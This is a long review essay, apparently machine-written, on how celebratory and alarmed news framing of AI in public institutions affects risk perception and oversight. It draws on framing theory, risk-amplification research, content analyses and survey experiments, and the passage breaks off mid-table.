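# How news framing of early AI adoption shapes institutional oversight and risk perception

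## What news framing is and how it could affect oversight

News framing is the way a news story presents an event through what the writer stresses and leaves out, which shapes what readers think the event is about. One reporter can present an event as a triumph and another can present it as a scandal without either writing a false sentence. Scholars of communication, politics and risk have studied framing since the 1970s, mostly in coverage of elections, wars, nuclear power and disease.

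Courts, welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and schools have begun to use AI systems to sort cases, flag suspects, draft documents and advise staff. Few people see these systems at work, so most learn about them from journalists. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp rise in AI news. This coverage might affect risk perception, meaning how likely and serious people judge a harm to be, which can differ a good deal from its measured frequency. It might also affect oversight, meaning the laws, regulators, audits, courts and internal reviews that can check, change or stop the use of a system. Researchers know a fair amount about the effect on risk perception but much less about the effect on oversight.

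### Frames

Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This selection promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what the remedy should be, though a text may cover only some of these. His example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War. Reporters picked out civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression and treated American support for the other side as the solution.

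The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani gave a more compact definition in a 1989 passage that *News framing* quotes: "a central organizing idea, or frame, for making sense of relevant events". Entman's definition covers what the writer does, while theirs covers the central idea of the story, from which readers gather what the matter is about.

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things, which *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes. An equivalence frame rewords a single fact. A government can report 5% unemployment or 95% employment, and people may think better of its economic programme when they hear the employment figure. An emphasis frame stresses one consideration instead of another. People tend to support government spending on the poor when a speaker presents it as a chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when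 the speaker presents it as a tax rise.

News framing is almost entirely emphasis framing, which stresses some aspects of an issue over others, and this makes its effects harder to interpret. People who change their minds after reading a story that emphasizes taxes may be reasoning sensibly from what they just learned, whereas a change caused by replacing "5% unemployed" with "95% employed" comes from the wording alone. Druckman thought such reasoning was the usual case and concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently.

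### One event, two opening lines

Suppose that a county benefits office adopts software that scores every claim for the likelihood of fraud. (The case is imaginary, figures included.) In the first three months the software flags 1,000 claims. Staff hold payment on all of them while they investigate, which takes three weeks on average. They find fraud in 300 and release the money for the other 700. A celebratory story might open like this:

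> The county benefits office caught 300 fraudulent claims in three months with the help of a new AI system, saving money for families who need it.

And an alarmed one like this:

> Seven hundred people who had done nothing wrong went weeks without their benefits after a county computer marked them as possible cheats.

Both lines fit the facts. They lead a reader to quite different questions.

| | Celebratory opening | Alarmed opening |
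|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fraud drains public money | Honest claimants lose their income |
| Cause | Why did investigators miss these claims before? | Why did the software flag honest people? |
| Blame | Who was cheating? | Who bought this system, and who checked its flags? |
| Remedy | Which other offices should have it? | Can the office switch it off and compensate people? |
| Left out | The 700 | The 300 |

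Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* lists several stock frames, and the celebratory opening uses the one called social progress, while the alarmed opening uses public accountability. A more pessimistic reporter could have used the "Pandora's box" frame, in which the software is out of control and there is no way back.

A conscientious reporter would probably mention the 700 in the celebratory story, perhaps well below the opening. Entman thought this does little good, because a few opposing facts scattered through a text don't change its dominant frame. Neither opening gives the number of honest claimants that human investigators delayed before the software arrived, which an auditor would want to know first. If the old procedure delayed 2,000 honest people to catch the same 300 cheats, the software is an improvement, and the alarmed story is misleading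 even though its statements are true.

### Tone and amount of coverage

A story's tone (positive, negative or neutral) is different from its frame, though people often confuse the two. A third opening line for the benefits office has a negative tone but keeps the efficiency frame: "The county's costly fraud software has caught only 300 cheats, half of what its maker promised." The reader wonders how to make the software catch more people, which would probably mean flagging more honest claimants too. A researcher who sorted stories by sentiment would group this one with the alarmed opening, although the two push an official in opposite directions. In 1993, Entman criticised researchers who simply add up positive and negative statements.

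Celebratory coverage here means news that presents a technology mainly as progress, efficiency or economic gain. Alarmed coverage means news that presents it mainly as a danger, an injustice or something out of control. Both terms refer to a story's frame, which usually but not always matches its tone.

Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage has on which problems the public and officials consider important. One article about the 700 claimants would probably change nothing at the county council, whereas forty might put the software on its next agenda. Amount, tone and frame usually occur together and are hard to separate. Sheafer (2007), in *How to evaluate It*, found that the importance people gave to an issue depended on the tone of its coverage as well as its prominence. Weaver (2007) noted that journalists' frames draw attention to a subject as well as to certain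 of its attributes. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar complained that scholars used "framing" so broadly that it overlapped with agenda-setting and ordinary persuasion. If a legislature passes an AI law after a year of alarmed headlines, we cannot tell from the sequence alone whether the tone of the headlines mattered or only their number.

### The social amplification of risk

The best-known account of how a news story could lead to regulation comes from risk analysis. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes provoke enormous public reactions. They used an idea from communications theory, that a signal grows or shrinks each time someone passes it on.

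In rough outline, it begins when an accident, a leak or a critical report sends out a signal. Scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends receive it, keep some parts and drop others, attach their values to what remains, and pass it on. The people they reach then complain, protest, stop buying, or press their representatives. These actions have further consequences, such as new regulation, higher insurance costs and lost trust, which can spread to other firms and technologies and even alter the original hazard. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are the riskiest phases of operation.

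How strongly the public reacts to an accident depends partly on what people think it means for the future. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little wider disturbance because people feel they understand trains, while a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal because it suggests that nobody is in control. For now, people presumably see AI systems in public offices more as they see reactors, so a modest error at a benefits office could cause more concern than the harm itself would explain.

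The reverse process is attenuation, in which a real hazard gets too little notice. The 1988 paper's examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) adds the American opioid crisis, describing research on how a muted public response to rising warning signals before 2011 allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency. The harm to the 700 claimants is a good candidate for attenuation because they are scattered, each has lost three weeks' money, and none of their cases is an obvious front-page story. A lack of coverage would be enough to cause this, even if no reporter praised the software.

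Critics have asked from the start what exactly gets amplified. *It was titanic*, a blog post from the James Hutton Institute, asks whether the coverage is out of proportion to the risk or the risk itself has grown. The 1988 paper rejects any division between "true" and "distorted" risk, yet it still relies on experts' estimates to call a reaction surprisingly large. The 2022 paper describes social amplification as a framework rather than a theory, reports the objection that nobody can test it, and acknowledges that researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into working out how it influences people. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 271,854 American news articles, likewise finds little research connecting amplification to its later effects on society. The framework is a decent guide to where to look for effects,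 but it doesn't show how large they are.

### From the story to the incident record

Finding out whether coverage changes oversight requires tracing its effects from the story to, in turn, the reader, the user of the system, the lawmaker or regulator, the public body that runs the system, the profession whose members work with it, and the incident record.

The reader may become more worried or less, or may not react at all. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, and *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of framing experiments by Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), found that framing effects exist but are limited. The user, in this case a caseworker, may stop double-checking flags after reading about 300 cheats, or start overriding them after reading about 700 innocent people. A lawmaker may hold a hearing, draft a bill or move the matter to another policy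 venue, meaning another body that can make the decision. A hearing may also break a policy monopoly, in which a small set of agencies, experts and firms makes decisions with little outside scrutiny.

The benefits office can keep the software, change it, suspend it or stop talking about it. Caseworkers' associations may adopt a professional norm (a written or unwritten rule of conduct) that a person must review every flag before anyone stops a payment. Someone may also file an incident report (a record of a harm or near-harm), which reporters and regulators will later use as evidence.

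Effects should fade along a chain like this. If each of the six links passed on half of the influence it received, under 2% would reach the record. But the links do not have to operate in order. A minister can read a news story and cancel a contract the same day, before voters have formed an opinion. Coverage probably has its largest effects through shortcuts like this.

### Why early coverage might matter more

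When a technology is new, most people have weak opinions about it or none, so a news story can easily sway them. The rules are also unwritten, and officials drafting a new rule have more room to react to the news than officials who must amend a statute. Vocabulary settles early too. Entman, drawing on Gamson, observed that once a term is widely accepted, speakers who use a different one risk sounding unreliable or incomprehensible. Whether people say "fraud detection" or "automated suspicion" may matter for years. Kasperson and colleagues argued in 1988 that the sides people take in a risk controversy anchor how they interpret later evidence.

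There is some evidence of lasting effects, though only over short periods. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that when British researchers followed opinion on genetically modified food through a burst of alarming news, perceived risk rose and fell with the coverage, but perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year. A year is much shorter than the life of a regulatory regime, and the fall in perceived risk is evidence against the idea that first impressions last. Some advocates are already acting on that idea anyway. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges people who want to influence AI policy after a first serious accident to work on the media environment beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction.

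### The rival view

News coverage may mostly follow events, interests and attitudes that already exist. Reporters write about AI when something happens, companies and campaigners with press offices supply the angle, and people who already distrust the welfare office will distrust its software regardless of the coverage. Favorable stories and lenient rules may then appear together because the same powerful interest produced both. Entman himself gives this view some support by calling the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a trace of the actors who competed to dominate it.

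Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to separate the effect of news coverage from other causes. The Los Angeles Times (1994), following the British journalist Henry Fairlie, attributed the near-paralysis of American nuclear power largely to scare coverage. But American utilities had already cut their orders for new reactors sharply by the mid-1970s, before the accident. The reactor core also partly melted, which gave regulators reasons to act regardless of the coverage.

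The best evidence that coverage affects oversight would come from cases where the amount of coverage varied for reasons unrelated to the event. Bryce and colleagues found that COVID-19 pushed other risk news out of the American press. A benefits scandal in April 2020 would therefore have received less coverage than an equally bad one in 2018. If the official response was also weaker, that would be only modest evidence that coverage made the difference, because the pandemic distracted officials too.

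### Three hypotheses

Early praise may lead to lenient oversight that lasts. For example, a benefits office might expand its software while nobody is asking questions, and contracts, staff cuts and legal exemptions would then make the change hard to undo. If so, places with more favorable early coverage should still have weaker audit requirements years later, even after the harms are known. If the rules tighten promptly after the first scandal, the praise did not matter much.

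Early alarm produces strict rules, which keep the software running under closer watch; withdrawal, which ends its use; or secrecy, which leaves it running with less scrutiny than before. If all three count as support for the hypothesis, it risks fitting any result, so it needs to specify when to expect each one. A reasonable guess is that rules follow where an outside body has authority over the office, withdrawal where the office can manage without the software, and secrecy where the office needs the software and nobody can force it to disclose anything.

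Alarmed and celebratory coverage both change which incidents get recorded. After an alarmed story, claimants who had blamed a late payment on bureaucracy may file complaints about the software. The number of complaints can then rise even if the software is making no more mistakes than before, an effect known as stimulated reporting. After a celebratory story, a caseworker who finds a wrong flag may correct it without reporting it. Official attention can shift in the same way. In 1984, amid public anxiety about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source.

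The recording hypothesis makes the other two harder to test, because researchers judge whether oversight was too lenient or too strict partly by counting incidents. A county with strict rules and an aggressive local paper could easily record more failures than a county with neither, and so appear riskier for people claiming benefits.

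## How the news portrays AI and who supplies the stories

Many news stories about AI begin with an announcement. The imaginary benefits office, or the firm that sold it the fraud software, would probably send reporters a press release about the 300 cheats. The office already has that figure and has good reason to publish it. The figure of 700 honest claimants is in the same files, but a reporter would have to think to ask for it. The celebratory story is therefore quicker to write, even if nobody is hiding anything.

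To find out how common such stories are, researchers use content analysis, which means sorting articles into fixed categories and counting how many fall into each.

### From announcement to headline

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a summary by the study's publisher, Oxford's Reuters Institute. The researchers concluded that outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims and treated AI as a private commercial matter, which left little room for public action.

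The 60% figure doesn't prove that the coverage was uncritical. Companies build most AI systems, so their product launches are often news, and an article about a launch can still be critical. The more serious complaint is that outlets presented AI as a competent answer to public problems and seldom mentioned the debate about its effects. That judgement comes from close reading, which is more subjective than counting.

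Business news is the clearest case of companies writing their own coverage. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) compared 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles on big data and AI, published by 21 news outlets between 2019 and 2024. Stories about AI as an investment relied heavily on press releases and sponsored articles and offered little criticism. They were common in the English sample and had no real counterpart in the Spanish one.

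Once an announcement arrives, the coverage depends a good deal on which subject the reporter usually covers. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by the New York Times, the Guardian and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo. The articles had 1,098 authors, but a handful of specialists dominated, including Cade Metz, who wrote close to 200 for Wired and the New York Times. A technology specialist who hears about the benefits office may well ask how the software works, while a welfare reporter may ask who couldn't pay the rent. That is a guess, because Nguyen and Hekman counted authors but did not compare reporters by subject.

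The headline is written last, and many readers see nothing else. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, studied 240 British articles on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) from March to December 2023. Words such as "transform" and "breakthrough" appeared in 64% of them, and words suggesting the tools were easy to use appeared in 23%. One headline read "New AI can alter any photo with the click of a mouse".

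The same articles contained far more words about concerns than about benefits. They tended to describe benefits vaguely ("opportunities") but named specific concerns, most often misinformation and the threat to human existence. Hype and alarm can appear in the same article and come from the same people. Paganoni and Becerra found that technology executives often shaped stories about human extinction, and they suspected that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful systems was partly a push for self-regulation.

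### Who gets quoted

A third of the distinct sources in the 2018 British sample came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The institute's follow-up on academics in AI news, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, puts their share at around 17% and argues that academics matter because they can assess a system's limits independently of the people selling it.

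*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) is the most careful count of who speaks in AI news. It covers AI articles published from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders found 6,841 frames in 1,588 articles and recorded who was speaking in each frame.

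| Who voiced the frame | Share of all frames | Share with journalists left out |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 63% | |
| Business | 13% | 36% |
| Scientists | 12% | 31% |
| Other experts, interest groups and citizens | 9% | 23% |
| Politicians | 3% | 9% |
| Police, judges and soldiers | 1% | 2% |

Business supplies about a third of the voices other than journalists, much as it did in Britain in 2018, though the match may be partly luck because one study counted distinct sources and the other counted frames. But journalists did most of the interpreting themselves, which is evidence against the idea that companies simply dictate the news. They were also nearly as favorable as the companies. When journalists described AI as practical progress, 79% of their statements were positive, compared with 83% for business people. Reporters may absorb the tone of the press releases they receive, or they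 may simply like the technology. Zai and colleagues could not tell which.

The people who run AI systems in public offices barely speak in this coverage. Police, judges and soldiers together voiced 47 of the 6,841 frames. Politicians voiced 222, and 26 of their 29 sweeping statements about AI's future were enthusiastic. Citizens, interest groups and experts from outside science, counted as one group, were the most critical.

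Calls for regulation or accountability were rare, no matter who was speaking. Zai and colleagues describe ethics as the least common frame, but they report 588 frames about ethics and only 301 about public accountability. If those counts are right, only about one frame in 23 concerned public accountability, the issue an overseer would most want the public to ask about.

### Whether coverage has become more critical

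According to Graves-Sandriman's summary, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found that AI coverage in five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 was typically positive but grew more negative. Nguyen and Hekman used a program to score the emotional tone of each article and also found that the news grew more critical over the decade. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and more than half of all the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation.

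Korneeva and colleagues (2023), in another study that Graves-Sandriman reviews, found instead that the tone of British and American news became more positive from 1980 to 2020. Both results can be right because the studies cover different periods and newspapers. Nguyen and Hekman's sample included two left-leaning papers, the New York Times and the Guardian, which were more negative than Wired and Gizmodo. A conservative paper might have shown a different trend.

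Events may explain much of any rise in criticism. Between 2012 and 2019 governments began to debate AI rules and several technology companies went through scandals.

Graves-Sandriman raises a different objection, that Nguyen and Hekman's 14 "frames" are really topics. Their program grouped articles that shared vocabulary, and the researchers named one group "A.I. & Healthcare". We can't tell from that label whether a writer presented a diagnostic tool as a triumph or a hazard. The objection seems correct, and it applies to many automated studies.

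### Six countries, 2022 to 2024

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the broadest study of AI risks in the news, examines which harms the press covers in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

The researchers searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 40 terms such as "artificial intelligence", "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", and found 921,057 links to articles from January 2022 to October 2024. After they removed news aggregators and sites that distribute press releases, 178,172 links remained. They could download only 31,252 of the articles because the others had disappeared or were behind a paywall.

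They then gave the articles to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which picked out the 20,935 that described some effect of AI on people or society. It summarized the 36,793 harms described in 12,385 articles and assigned each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

About 40% of the articles reported a harm, while about 8,500 described effects of AI but no harm. The shares below are percentages of the 12,385 articles that reported a harm. They add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

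| Risk category | All | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36% | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 19% | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
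| Misinformation | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 15% | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| Articles reporting a harm | 12,385 | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

The largest category includes lost jobs, inequality, weak regulation and data centers' electricity use. The misuse category covers fraud, cyberattacks, propaganda and surveillance. Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the countries in every category except privacy.

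Those differences are harder to interpret. The Daily Maverick supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that debates about the legacy of apartheid may explain South Africa's attention to discrimination, though they admit they lack expertise on the country. The preferences of a few editors at one website would explain it about as well. South Africa's 45% also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points because it is based on only 206 articles.

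### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues also sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared least often in outlets on the right, in 26% of their articles about harm, compared with 37% on the left and 40% on the center-right. Misuse (43%, compared with 36% on the left) and discrimination (36%, compared with 25%) appeared most often in outlets on the right. Both sides covered misinformation about equally often.

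Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets meant different things by discrimination. Outlets on the right complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT favored the left. Outlets on the left wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and about Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant after a facial recognition tool matched her face to a suspect's. An official who saw only how often each side raised discrimination would conclude that they shared a worry, but their complaints would lead to different rules.

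In Britain in 2018, Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasized ethics and discrimination. By 2024, right-leaning American outlets devoted a larger share of their articles to discrimination than left-leaning ones did, though they focused on different victims.

The labels also obscure which outlets wrote most of the articles. Five sites, including Hot Air and NewsBusters, produced about 430 of the roughly 460 articles in the "right" group. Forbes and Fortune produced about four-fifths of the "right-center" group, which probably explains why that group wrote so much about the economy. The comparison therefore contrasts some conservative websites with two business magazines at least as much as it contrasts two degrees of conservatism.

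### The risk that reporters cover least

Human-computer interaction, the category at the bottom of the table in all six countries, consists of over-reliance, in which people trust a system more than they should, and loss of human agency, in which people hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. These may be the most important dangers when officials use AI, because the usual safeguard is that a person makes the final decision. That safeguard doesn't work if caseworkers stop checking the fraud flags.

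The 9% figure probably understates the coverage. GPT-4o had to place each harm in a single category, and Allaham and colleagues list Woodruff's arrest under discrimination, although an officer also had to act on the false match. The model was also least reliable in the category behind the 9% figure. It scored 0.90 on average against the researchers' own labels for 300 harms, but only 0.76 in this category, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The 0.76 is itself uncertain because it rests on few examples. If an article that mentions such a harm usually mentions it once, these harms make up about 3% of the total, so the 300 would have included only about ten.

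How neglected over-reliance appears in the news depends heavily on how researchers categorize risks. Nguyen and Hekman did not include over-reliance among the four risks they searched for, so their results don't show how often the news mentions it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, studied news about the use of language models in health and found that 62% of the articles mentioned "risks to individuals", a category that includes over-reliance but also job losses and fading skills.

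Even so, reporters probably write too little about over-reliance. A caseworker stops checking an AI's output gradually, which gives reporters no event to cover, whereas a wrongful arrest has a date, a victim and usually a lawyer who will talk. Outlets that do cover over-reliance disagree about what it is. The left-leaning American outlets wrote about doctors who accept an AI's output "without sufficient scrutiny", while those on the right wrote more about loneliness and weaker human ties.

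### Governments, police and hospitals

Paganoni and Becerra found that news stories about AI in government were "rather optimistic" unless they touched on espionage or national security. Writers either asserted that AI mattered for national development or assumed that it could solve complicated social problems. One headline, translated from Spanish, reads like a government announcement: "Government presents surveillance program with artificial intelligence".

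Police use of AI gets harsher coverage. English-language articles about facial recognition and predictive policing often invoked Big Brother, and one headline called the tools "Orwellian technologies". The Spanish-language articles covered the subject much less. The benefits office's fraud software could be framed either way, since it is both a government efficiency project and a way of watching people, and the frame may depend on which of these a reporter sees first. Paganoni and Becerra based these descriptions on close reading and don't report what share of articles fit them, so the descriptions are better evidence of what such stories look like than of how many there are.

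Nguyen and Hekman describe a study by Bunz and Braghieri, who read four decades of British and American news on medical AI and found that it often presented the machine as in some way superior to human experts. Nguyen and Hekman object that this framing hides the people who built the system, which makes it harder to ask who is responsible. The framing could also encourage doctors to rely too much on AI, though neither study examined doctors.

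Recent American health news is less admiring. Zhou and colleagues analyzed 2,254 news articles about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, along with research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts. The news articles were neutral in tone on average, but more negative than the other four sources. About 79% of them mentioned problems such as invented or biased information, compared with 57% of the press releases. Health journalists evidently add some doubts that research institutions leave out, although the articles weren't necessarily based on the press releases in the study.

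Three-quarters of the articles presented the subject through a particular case or event, while fewer than a third placed it in a wider social context. Fewer than 3% explained that a language model generates likely text instead of looking up facts. A reader could therefore learn that a chatbot gave someone bad advice, but not why chatbots will continue to make such mistakes.

Some of the most important stories about AI in public offices came from reporting rather than announcements. Journalists investigated COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, and helped to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal. Such articles also end up in databases of AI incidents, which use many newspaper reports as sources. Investigations are probably a tiny share of any sample of AI news, because they take months to produce, while a product story takes an afternoon.

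### What counting articles cannot show

Zai and colleagues had people and software analyze the same articles and got very different results. Politicians supplied 3.2% of the voices by the human count and 32.8% by the software's, more than any other group. The human coders rated most talk of AI as practical progress favorable, while the software rated most of it unfavorable.

The software looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, so it counted a minister as a speaker even if an article only mentioned him or her. It mostly missed journalists, who rarely name themselves. It judged tone by which words appeared together and took little account of context. A positive article about an AI that detects cancer, for example, is full of grim words. Researchers who used only the software would have reported that politicians led the debate and that its tone was rather negative.

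Human coders are more sensitive to context, but they disagree with one another too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Zai's coders scored about 0.70 in identifying frames. The labels from Allaham and colleagues' language model matched the researchers' own well overall, and such models will probably replace the older software. But it is easier to agree on the type of harm in a story than on its central idea.

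The samples also have gaps. Allaham and colleagues could download fewer than one in five of the articles they wanted, and readers who pay for news may see a different mixture of risks. Zai and colleagues searched for "artificial intelligence" written out in full, and their sample ends two weeks before ChatGPT's release. None of the samples described here extends beyond December 2024, so they miss nearly two years of news. Most studies also count a front-page investigation and a short item about a gadget as one article each, although the investigation might force a minister to resign.

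Counting articles also doesn't show how much coverage a risk deserves. If over-reliance caused 2% of the harm from AI, 9% of the articles would be generous, but if it caused half, 9% would be far too little. Nobody has a good estimate of the true proportion.

Entman warned that a frame can appear in a text without influencing anyone, and counting articles can't show whether it did. American conservatives may worry about censorship by AI because their news sites write about it, or the sites may write about it because their readers already worry. Counting also can't show whether a regulator read any of the articles. To find out whether a story about 700 wronged claimants alarms people more than one about 300 cheats, a researcher has to show each story to a different, randomly chosen group of readers and ask how alarmed they are.

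## What framing experiments show about readers' judgement of risk

In a framing experiment, researchers recruit a few thousand people, usually through an online panel, and randomly assign each person to read a favorable text about AI, an unfavorable one or neither. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment spreads optimists, pessimists and people who distrust the government roughly evenly across the groups, so if the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

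The control group, which reads neither text, shows where opinion would have stood without either. If people who read praise end up one point more positive about AI than people who read criticism, either the praise or the criticism might have caused the whole difference, and researchers need the control group to tell which. Some researchers also question people before they read anything. In the experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of material about its risks.

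### A good article, a bad article and no article

The most informative experiment on full-length articles about AI was run in the United States in May 2024 and funded by Georgia State University. A survey company matched its 3,165 respondents to the census. All of them read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group of 1,330 read nothing else. Another 829 read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, which said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient jobs, safer streets through facial recognition, and personalized teaching. The remaining 877 read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects negatively. Instead of personalized teaching, for example, it described pupils who never learn to write and who see more of their devices than of their teachers.

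Everyone then rated, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive), how future advances in AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the negative article lowered it by 0.80.

The researchers also asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's further development. The positive article did not reduce support for regulation, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The negative article increased it by 0.21 points on another seven-point scale.

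The effect is about a fifth of one step, the same as if 21 out of every 100 readers had moved up one step, say from 5 to 6, and the other 79 had stayed put. Given the margin of error implied by the reported p-value, it could range from roughly 0.05 to 0.37, so it is probably real but may be tiny. It comes from a single article that takes about two minutes to read.

The negative article also lowered people's confidence that science solves more problems than it creates (by 0.22) and made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications (by 0.31). The positive article changed neither view.

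Two other results need caution. The researchers asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether people supported its further development. For both questions, the published text reports a rise of 0.24 (p = .002) after the positive article and a fall of 0.67 (p = .001) after the negative one. The identical results could be a coincidence, but a copying error is much more likely, in which case at least one set is wrong. The direction of both effects is plausible, but their reported sizes are unreliable.

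A subtler weakness is that the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to read. The people left in the two reading groups may therefore be more patient, or more interested in AI, than the people in the control group. The control group is also about 50% larger than either reading group, possibly because many hurried readers were removed, though the researchers may have planned it that way. If the remaining readers were already 0.2 points gloomier about AI than the control group, the true effects of praise and alarm would both be 0.60 points, in opposite directions, and the twofold difference between them would disappear.

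### Shorter texts and a narrower subject

Four years earlier, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested a much smaller intervention in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they showed 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, and some participants also read one more sentence. One version, the social progress frame, stated that "some say" AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another, the Pandora's box frame, stated that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity.

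On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the control group averaged 2.50, the social progress group 2.59 and the Pandora's box group 2.41. The two framed groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the control group.

Some participants also saw pictures: Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly household robots, or the killer machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the optimistic sentence came with the voice assistants and lowest (2.22) when the pessimistic one came with the film villains. That half-point gap is probably an overestimate, since it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people in each. But it suggests that illustrating a story about a benefits office with a red-eyed robot affects how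 readers respond to it.

The larger effects in 2024 may come from the longer texts, as the researchers suggested. It is hard to be sure, because ChatGPT was released between the two experiments and the questions were different.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested one-paragraph texts on 2,142 Americans. The positive paragraph explained how AI could cut the energy that buildings use. The negative one warned that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at a slightly positive 8.5. The positive paragraph raised this rating by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4.

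Attitudes to regulation changed much less. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the negative paragraph and fell by 4.2 after the positive one. The paper's abstract reports both as findings, but the fall is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The rise is significant only under the one-sided test that the researchers had announced in advance, and would narrowly miss the 5% level in a two-sided test.

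Some participants read that the figures in the same paragraphs came from a scientific study, and others that they came from a news article. This made almost no difference. Among more than a dozen outcomes, the only exception was people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, which looks like chance. Since the named source seems to matter little, companies quoted in AI news probably influence readers mainly by supplying the content. But a company's name might matter more than a scientist's or a journalist's, and Brodeur and colleagues did not test one.

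### Whether alarm outweighs praise

The three experiments with control groups used different scales. Dividing each shift by the length of its scale makes them roughly comparable.

| Experiment and question | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia State: AI's impact on daily life | +6.7% | −13.3% |
| Georgia State: importance of federal regulation | no reliable change | +3.5% |
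| Bingaman and colleagues: support for AI | +2.3% (not reliable) | −2.3% (not reliable) |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI's impact on the environment | +10.3% | −14.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI's impact on humanity | +0.9% (not reliable) | −5.3% |
| Brodeur and colleagues: stricter environmental rules | −2.1% (not reliable) | +2.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues: subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +7.7% | −3.1% |
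| Brodeur and colleagues: intention to use chatbots | −0.3% (not reliable) | −4.7% |

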